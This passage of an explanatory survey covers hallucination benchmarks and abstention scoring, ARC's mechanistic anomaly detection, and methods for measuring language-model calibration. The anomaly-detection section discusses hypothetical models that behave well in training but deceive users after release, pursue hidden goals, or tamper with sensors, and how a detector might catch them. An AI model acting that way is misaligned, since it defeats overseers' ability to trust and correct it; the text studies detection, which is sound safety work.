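*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues wanted models to skip questions they weren't confident about, but developers often report only the accuracy.

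Kalai and colleagues used it to test whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know". In February 2026 they tested this method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They asked the questions first with no mention of scoring and then with a stated penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9.

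Each arrow in the table runs from the model's ordinary answers to its answers with the check. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

| Model | Right, scoring unstated | Wrong, scoring unstated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
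| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions didn't mention scoring, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

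The improvement at a penalty of 0 doesn't show that a method based on abstention can do well on a test of pure accuracy. Abstaining is pointless at that penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers, which unsurprisingly works better than making a single attempt.

Stating the penalty helps, but the check also improves scores when the models aren't told about the penalty. If the answers to the original questions are rescored with a penalty of 1 that the models never saw, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty without the check raises it only to 0.18. The check also helped Gemini 3 Pro more than stating the penalty did, and the effects were about equal for the other two models.

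At penalties of 3 and 9, the ordinary answers of all four models scored below zero, so each model would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, and at a penalty of 9 it means fewer than 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more whenever the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. The models may instead be able to estimate their chances fairly well but not act on the estimates when the instructions call for it. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because nobody asked the models how confident they were.

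### From the proofs to real developers

The theorems about pretraining depend on fairly mild assumptions. One is that the training text contains no errors, but the errors in real text should make hallucination worse. Kalai and colleagues also cite follow-up experiments that largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. The main limit is that the theorems describe base models, while most people use models that have had a lot of further training.

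The case against benchmarks is weaker. The proof shows that a model built to maximise accuracy would never abstain, but not that developers build models this way. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they don't measure how strong this effect is. OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), is more cautious and concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

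The effect is probably real, since companies compete on these scores and a method that lowers them is hard to justify internally. If so, optimisation pressure is suppressing a signal even though nobody wants that result. But the article's own data show that the pressure isn't overwhelming. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when nobody had mentioned a penalty. Anthropic has also reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, and the benchmark AA-Omniscience penalises errors too. The article's remark that language models are "always in exam mode" is therefore too strong. When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini cut its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5% and got 21.8% of answers right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so it had evidently been guessing less than it could.

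Reward models, like benchmarks, can reward guessing. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn to favour confident, fluent answers because human raters do. Changing every leaderboard would not remove this pressure. The SimpleQA experiment involved no training, so it shows which scoring rules would favour one particular method, but not whether models developed under open rubrics would hallucinate less.

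### Would stated penalties help in ordinary use?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so tests that leave the scoring unstated are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't. Its scores would then improve on tests that state their scoring rules, but users would see little change. This is a serious possibility because GPT-5-mini's behavior changed sharply in response to a single instruction.

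Someone other than the user could state the penalty. The preprint suggests that a benchmark could put it in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A company running a medical service could do the same, setting a high threshold once for all its users. This would work only if models followed the threshold reliably, and the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that early 2026 models didn't. Kalai and colleagues also suggest keeping some tests that don't state their scoring but have penalties suited to the context. These would measure whether a model can judge for itself how much an error matters, though they add that assessing different harms is hard.

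Wei Xing, an assistant professor, raises a commercial objection in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay on Live Science. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, so a chatbot that often declined would lose them, and that working out whether to answer takes extra computation. The method in the experiment does take extra computation, because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. OpenAI argues in a blog post that recognizing one's limits can take little computation. For example, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori. That is an easy case, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model with some Māori has to determine how confident it is. To suit different users, a consumer chatbot could set a low confidence threshold for answering, and a legal or medical service a high one. Xing's objection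 is strongest against a single strict threshold for everyone, which Kalai and colleagues don't propose.

A model that can look up facts has less need to guess, and OpenAI says that some models already get close to 100% on SimpleQA. But some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public, and accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

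The grading scheme also has only three categories: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" doesn't fit neatly into any of them, and one wrong date in a long biography could count the same as a biography that is wrong throughout. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call this "a false trichotomy" but defend it as better than the false dichotomy that most benchmarks use now.

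## Detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons: the theory

Penalties for wrong answers work only if a grader can tell which answers are wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) addresses cases in which a bad output looks exactly like a good one. In a 2022 post for ARC, Paul Christiano explained the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner picks a security plan for which it predicts footage of an undisturbed diamond. A plan can produce that footage by keeping the diamond safe, or by tampering with the cameras while someone takes the diamond. The footage is the same either way, but the model probably arrives at its prediction differently when the plan involves tampering. ARC hopes to detect that difference inside the model. It calls the wider problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means extracting information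 that a model has in effect worked out but that isn't shown in its output.

### The procedure

In outline, MAD has three steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of situations in which the cameras show the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation of why the model so regularly predicts a diamond in these situations. The explanation has to refer to the model's weights and inputs. For example, the model might represent a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next.
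3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, sound the alarm.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation about a stable arrangement of atoms no longer applies. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica should set off the alarm. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them far, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

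A real model would probably have many mechanisms that lead it to predict a diamond. If the trusted set isn't perfectly clean, tampering could explain some of the predictions in it. To allow for this, the developer chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of the trusted behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for. Any selection of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour might then be the full list of good ones. The detector looks for such a selection that fails to explain the new prediction, and flags the prediction if it finds one.

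The table shows how this would work for four invented mechanisms and three values of ε.

| Why the model predicts a diamond | Share of trusted set | ε = 1% | ε = 0.2% | ε = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 95% | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A cleaner lifts it and puts it back | 4.6% | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A guard stops a thief | 0.3% | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
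| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

At 1%, the detector can leave out the guard and still explain enough of the trusted behaviour, so it gives a false alarm whenever a guard does the job. At 0.05%, it can't leave out even the tampering, so it treats tampering as normal. Only the middle value works, and a developer who doesn't know how much tampering the trusted set contains can't be sure of finding it. There may also be no suitable value, as in Christiano's case of a billion equally common good mechanisms and an ε of one in a billion, where the detector can't distinguish any one of them from tampering.

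The method also needs explanations that can be divided into separate parts, like the terms of a sum. If the detector could include or exclude individual cases arbitrarily, the test would be meaningless.

The same procedure might catch a model that behaves well in training for one reason and badly after release for another. Christiano imagines a video-prediction model that chooses the outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. After release, it concludes that false predictions would help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the network, so a list of active parts might not distinguish them. But the explanation from training should fail to cover the behaviour after release, because the predictions in training vary only with the model's beliefs about the videos,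 while those after release also vary with its strategy.

If a case triggers the alarm, developers can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano acknowledges that this isn't enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can work out what the model should have done.

### What counts as an explanation

Mathematical proof is the strictest kind of explanation, but it is probably too strict for large networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a project that proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small language-model-style network. Checking every possible input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interactions between the parts of a network, even when the interactions hardly matter.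 It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random immediately gives that answer.

ARC therefore wants to use heuristic explanations. In a heuristic explanation, you assume things are unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and then you revise the estimate. For the small network, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower limits did.

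The default rule is called the presumption of independence: someone who knows nothing about how X and Y are related should estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*). Mathematicians already use this reasoning to estimate how many twin primes there are, meaning primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%. The most important is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. The rule gives the same first estimate for primes one apart, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Anyone who notices this has to revise the estimate.

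Christiano and colleagues also show how the rule can go wrong in a small logic circuit. The following version has the same probabilities. It takes three random bits, a, b and c, and makes three checks:

- L: at least one of a and b is 1 (probability 3/4)
- M: a and c differ (probability 1/2)
- R: at least one of b and c is 1 (probability 3/4)

The circuit then combines the checks into two conditions, "L and M" and "M and R", and outputs 1 if exactly one holds. The estimate changes as an estimator learns about the correlations.

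| What the estimator takes into account | Estimated chance that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| No correlations, so each condition has a chance of 3/8 | 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or 47% |
| Both conditions need M | 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) = 3/16, or 19% |
| When M holds, L and R both hold if b is 1, and only one of them holds if b is 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 25% |

The last figure is exact, since the output is 1 for two of the eight possible inputs. Each correction here brought the estimate closer to the truth, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by guessing that their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the guess worse. Someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could look for facts like this.

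The corrections are easy to do by hand for three bits, but for a neural network, ARC would need a general rule for combining any set of arguments into an estimate. Christiano and colleagues list six properties the rule should have. For example, its estimates should be consistent with proofs and should not depend on irrelevant arguments or the order of the arguments. They knew of no rule with all six properties, and their own best attempt often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

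A developer also needs a way to choose between explanations, and ARC proposes one called surprise accounting. It measures how surprising a behaviour remains given the explanation, then adds how surprising the explanation itself is, so that an explanation can't score well just by listing the behaviour case by case. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing a particular way.

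ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and is divided into two halves. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
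| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete. It shows that the two halves are exact opposites, so one of them is always TRUE, and so is the final OR. Under this measure, even a table of memorised facts counts as a good explanation if the network has memorised those facts and nothing shorter accounts for its answers. ARC hopes that gradient descent, the method that trains the network, could also find explanations by minimising total surprise during training.

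### Failures too rare to test for

ARC also wants to use explanations for low probability estimation. The goal is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in testing, rather than to check a single output. Finding no failures on 10,000 test inputs can't show whether the failure rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, tracking the average of each neuron and how small groups of neurons vary together, without running any input through the network. In one experiment, each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and the "catastrophe" was an unusually high value.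 Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method had a typical error under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Sampling with that much computation would almost always find no such events. The method beat all the alternatives until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

This is encouraging for rare failures, but the method depends on the weights being random, and it works less well on deep networks. With eight hidden layers of the same width, its most detailed version was less accurate than sampling given the same amount of computation.

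The broader conjecture behind this work is the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center, states that for any type of network and any level of precision, there is a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. "Mechanistic" has no exact definition, but such a method must not rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour.

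The overview illustrates the distinction with the roughly one billion numbers below 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 200, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic method that finds no connection between the scores counts every unchecked number as 0, so its estimate is 200 divided by about a billion. This rule makes sense, though it looks wasteful, for a model that might be behaving well only while people are testing it, because good behaviour on 1,000 tests would then be weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

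### Hidden goals and harmless surprises

A model with a hidden goal might have the same reason for behaving well in training and betraying its users later, since each serves its goal at the time. In a comment on ARC's post, Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning could in this way be part of the normal explanation from the start. Christiano replied there that the detector could look at the decision inside the reasoning. If the model always considers whether to tell the truth, and in training always decides that it should, the detector can replace that decision with a fixed "tell the truth" and still explain everything in the trusted set. The fixed version can't explain a later lie, so the detector flags the lie.

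This seems a good answer if the model never cheated in training. If it cheated occasionally, the fixed version explains the trusted set slightly less well, and it remains usable only if ε is larger than the share of cases involving cheating. The reply also treats as suspicious any departure from a decision that never varied in training. Suppose a model guarding a building has always decided not to call the fire brigade. The first time there is a fire, calling would be right, but the detector could flag the call in the same way as the lie.

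Harmless novelty is a serious problem for MAD. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a clever new defence against a thief is an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera, just as tampering is. Another commenter, Vaniver, raised the case of a new cancer drug, which can't cure a patient for the normal reason if no drug has cured one before. Christiano replied that the cure can be new as long as the patient appears healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy.

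To separate the two, ARC suggests using several sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. In the trusted set, the two sensors' readings agree because both depend on whether the diamond is safe. A new defence also makes them agree by keeping the diamond safe, so the usual explanation still applies. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings agree even though the diamond isn't safe. The detector can then explain each reading by the tampering without explaining why they agree, so it sounds the alarm.

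A detector could also look for tampering by leaving out parts of a plan and checking whether the model predicts that the sensors will contradict one another. They may do so if only half of a plan to fake the readings is carried out. With half of a plan to protect the diamond, the thief may succeed, but the sensors will agree that the diamond is gone. This test fails if the thief is also attacking the sensors, because leaving out half of an honest plan to protect the sensors could also produce a contradiction, and the detector would then flag that plan.

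Nobody knows how often harmless novelty would set off the alarm, because there is no working algorithm to test. People could investigate each alarm if only a nanobot attack on the vault triggered it, but most alarms would probably be false if an unfamiliar make of drill were enough. False alarms matter less where someone can easily check each flagged case, and Christiano suggests that extra oversight of all unfamiliar situations might be acceptable when the aim is to catch deception.

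### Trusting the reasons in the trusted set

People usually check a trusted set by looking at the outputs, but MAD also needs the reasons behind them to be good. Stricter checks on the answers wouldn't expose a model that gets its diagnoses right by guessing from the wording of the questions.

A larger, more varied set would reduce false alarms by including more harmless mechanisms, but it would also make it harder to be sure that none of the outputs had a bad cause. Tests in which someone knows exactly what happened would be more trustworthy, but they are likely to be simpler than the situations in which the model is later used.

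Some behaviour also depends on facts about the world that no analysis of the network can explain. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appear together in its training text. An explanation has to accept this as a fact, but it would be useless for safety if it also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact. The Alignment Research Center's overview proposes using samples to learn about the data, but never about the model. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped nature in that way. This distinction is sensible, though it is less secure if the data include text that other people or AI systems wrote to mislead.

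### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

MAD would also fail if tampering were a different mechanism from the normal one but no practical test could distinguish them. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center compares this to testing for prime numbers. One simple test of whether *n* is prime picks a smaller number *a*, raises it to the power *n* and checks whether dividing the result by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Every prime passes for every choice of *a*, but so do some rare non-primes called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who knew only this test and searched for a prime with some rare property might find a Carmichael number instead.

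Mathematicians now have tests that exclude Carmichael numbers, but the simple test was known for many years before anyone found better ones. Similarly, a network could learn to predict good-looking footage without the network or anyone else having a way to tell which predictions involved tampering. ARC's post gives no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient test can tell apart. It still puts the chance at only about 20% that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering.

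If it is false, understanding the network wouldn't help either, because people would need the same missing test to recognise tampering. Developers would have to rely on something else, such as sensors so numerous and well protected that doing the job properly is easier than faking the readings.

Ramana Kumar objected that the approach can't be wrong, because it defines knowing that the diamond is gone as having a different explanation for the prediction. Christiano replied in a comment on ARC's post that several steps could fail, including defining explanations, finding them and avoiding false alarms. He added that once the method exists, researchers could test whether it detects differences that people recognise independently. One of his examples is a story in which a character gives a wrong answer. The model might have written it because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it has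 inferred that the character wouldn't know it. Researchers have already tested cruder detectors on models with planted backdoors and on deliberately "quirky" models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports high accuracy on some of its tasks.

### The programme in 2026

MAD is now an optional part of ARC's plan. The Alignment Research Center's overview, which gives one researcher's view of the work, describes a plan centred on estimation:

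1. Monitor a model's training and record each new piece of structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Turn that record into advice for an estimator.
3. Estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.
4. Train the model to bring the estimate down.

According to the overview, nobody has yet stated the hope behind MAD as a precise mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. Its writer can't describe how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many people there remain optimistic. The work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models perform well.

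The change of emphasis is reasonable, because researchers can check an estimate against the true value and see which method is better. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the center's algorithms for random networks. But the vault problem is no closer to being solved than it was in 2022, because an estimate of how often a model will fail doesn't identify the particular output that fails.

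Moving from random networks to trained ones is the main obstacle. Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned. They suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of structure and randomness. ARC acknowledges in its overview that its researchers don't yet fully understand how to find such structure and give it to an estimator in even one non-trivial example.

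ARC wants to watch training because a finished network may be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism equally well, researchers could see it only while it was forming.

Even if every behaviour of a network has an explanation, finding it may take too much compute to be practical alongside training. Nobody has shown that it is practical for a large trained model. The history of mathematics is somewhat encouraging because people have usually managed to explain the patterns they found. But they found those patterns by hand, and gradient descent produces far more complicated ones.

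In the last step of the plan, training could also favour models whose risk the estimator underestimates. ARC therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate even for models selected in this way, which is much harder than being accurate on average for random models.

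## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy: experiments

Unlike a full mechanistic anomaly detector, a model's confidence can already be tested, using a set of questions whose answers can be checked. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested it on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with an estimate for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. Thirteen turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of the other 87, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

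### Measures of calibration

The most common measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). You sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, then find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The calculation for the 87 conjectures is as follows.

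| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 10.3% | | ECE = 0.51 |

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A stated chance of 80% scores 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

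The model's stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. This evidence is weak because 5 of the 9 solutions came from two arguments, each of which settled several related problems.

Giving every problem a 10% chance, a figure chosen with hindsight, would have produced an ECE of 0.003 and a Brier score of 0.093, both far better than the model's, but an AUROC of only 0.5. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of better calibration with worse ranking, from a comparison of several ways to get a confidence score for the same model's answers. A small classifier that read the model's activations had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The probability that the model gave to the words of its answer had an ECE of 0.36 and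 an AUROC of 0.72. The second score is much better for deciding which answers to check, even though its percentages are badly wrong.

ECE figures from different studies are hard to compare. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Some score only the model's chosen answer and others score every option. Wide bins can also hide calibration errors, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

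### Token probabilities

The easiest way to measure a network's confidence is to use the probability it already computes for each possible output. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that for modern image classifiers, these probabilities no longer matched their accuracy. An old five-layer network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They explained this by arguing that once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

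They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The developer picks the number that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out cases. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that later cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

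Early language models seemed better calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options and found that larger models were better calibrated. Models trained further on human feedback seemed miscalibrated, though adjusting the temperature largely fixed this. In 2023 OpenAI reported a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

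Post-training still worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) before and after post-training. Average accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge rose from 68% to 73%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all six models, from an average of 0.06 to 0.22. Most of this increase remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so the training itself was mainly responsible.

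Token probabilities take almost no computation to obtain, but companies often don't make them available for their commercial models. They work best when each answer is a single letter. With free text, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", which makes its confidence in the answer look too low. Reasoning causes the opposite problem. Damani and colleagues point out that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer out, the probability is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

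To avoid the wording problem, researchers can show a model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability the model gives to the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues called this P(True). It takes one more query, and it worked better when they first showed the model several of its own attempts at the question. But models tend to favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was on average 16 percentage points higher when an answer was presented as the model's own reply than when the same answer was part of the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence without any further queries, but doesn't eliminate it.

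### Stated percentages

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, and the answer takes only a few extra words. This worked badly in the six open-weight models. After post-training, stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) in all six, and the preference for "own" answers was slightly larger, at 18 points.

The best commercial models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Some questions needed exact arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and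 one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%.

These Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is always right and always certain gets a perfect 0. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasn't the best calibrated, but its score matched Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places. The five models that scored worse than the guessing baseline are better evidence that an accurate model can be poorly calibrated, since several of them were reasonably accurate.

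Newer models still differ a lot in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models folders of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 98.5%, and got 83% right. Withholding answers below 90% confidence would therefore have caught none of its errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 94.5%, and got 94.8% of them right. It was less reliable just below that range, where it gave 20 answers a confidence of about 86% and got 65% right. The automatic grader sometimes rejected right answers, for example because it didn't match "$8.4M" with "$8.4 million", so the test probably overstates both models' overconfidence.

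A single percentage also can't show which part of a long answer is wrong. When Fable 5 helped Sánchez prepare the paper, it produced accurate tables and three false claims about how the study worked, all in the same tone.

### Agreement among samples

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call arbitrary errors like this confabulations.

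Comparing the wording of repeated answers would produce many false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in form. Semantic entropy compares the meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Have a language model check each pair, and group two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread among different meanings.

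The simplest version of semantic entropy counts how many answers share each meaning. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 bits, a seven-to-three split between two meanings has 0.88 bits, and ten different meanings have 3.3 bits. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. P(True), entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, and a classifier trained on activations all scored between 0.69 and 0.70.

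The method needs no labelled examples, but each question takes about ten times as much computation, not counting the comparisons between answers. The system must also split a long text into separate claims and generate questions that each claim would answer. Grouping can fail too, as when the system treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply. The more serious limit, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that sampling can't catch a falsehood the model repeats every time.

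### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right. It adds very little computing time, but training it requires access to the activations and a large set of answers marked right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor, called P(IK) for "I know", to work before the model answered. After training on trivia, it could also separate the maths and coding problems that the model could solve from those it couldn't, though its percentages there were poorly calibrated. The predicted probability also rose when the researchers added a document containing the answer, so it didn't depend only on how hard the question was.

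Probes don't depend on a model's answers varying, so they might be the best way to catch falsehoods that it repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs for each method.

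| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the dataset it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same-dataset probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

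Semantic entropy fails partly because the test errors are, by definition, those on which all the samples agree. It can even do worse than guessing, since right answers sometimes vary a little and these errors don't. This definition doesn't guarantee the drop for the other methods, so their drop suggests that a model processes a repeated falsehood much as it processes a fact.

Tan and colleagues found that, among models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary between samples became much rarer with size, while errors that repeat stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow, because a larger share will be repeated.

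A second model helps because it often makes different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. The last row of the table comes from running the second model on the first model's answer and training another probe on the second model's activations. But different models' errors aren't fully independent. In Sánchez's test, models from six companies tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional re-marking.

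### Training a model to report its confidence

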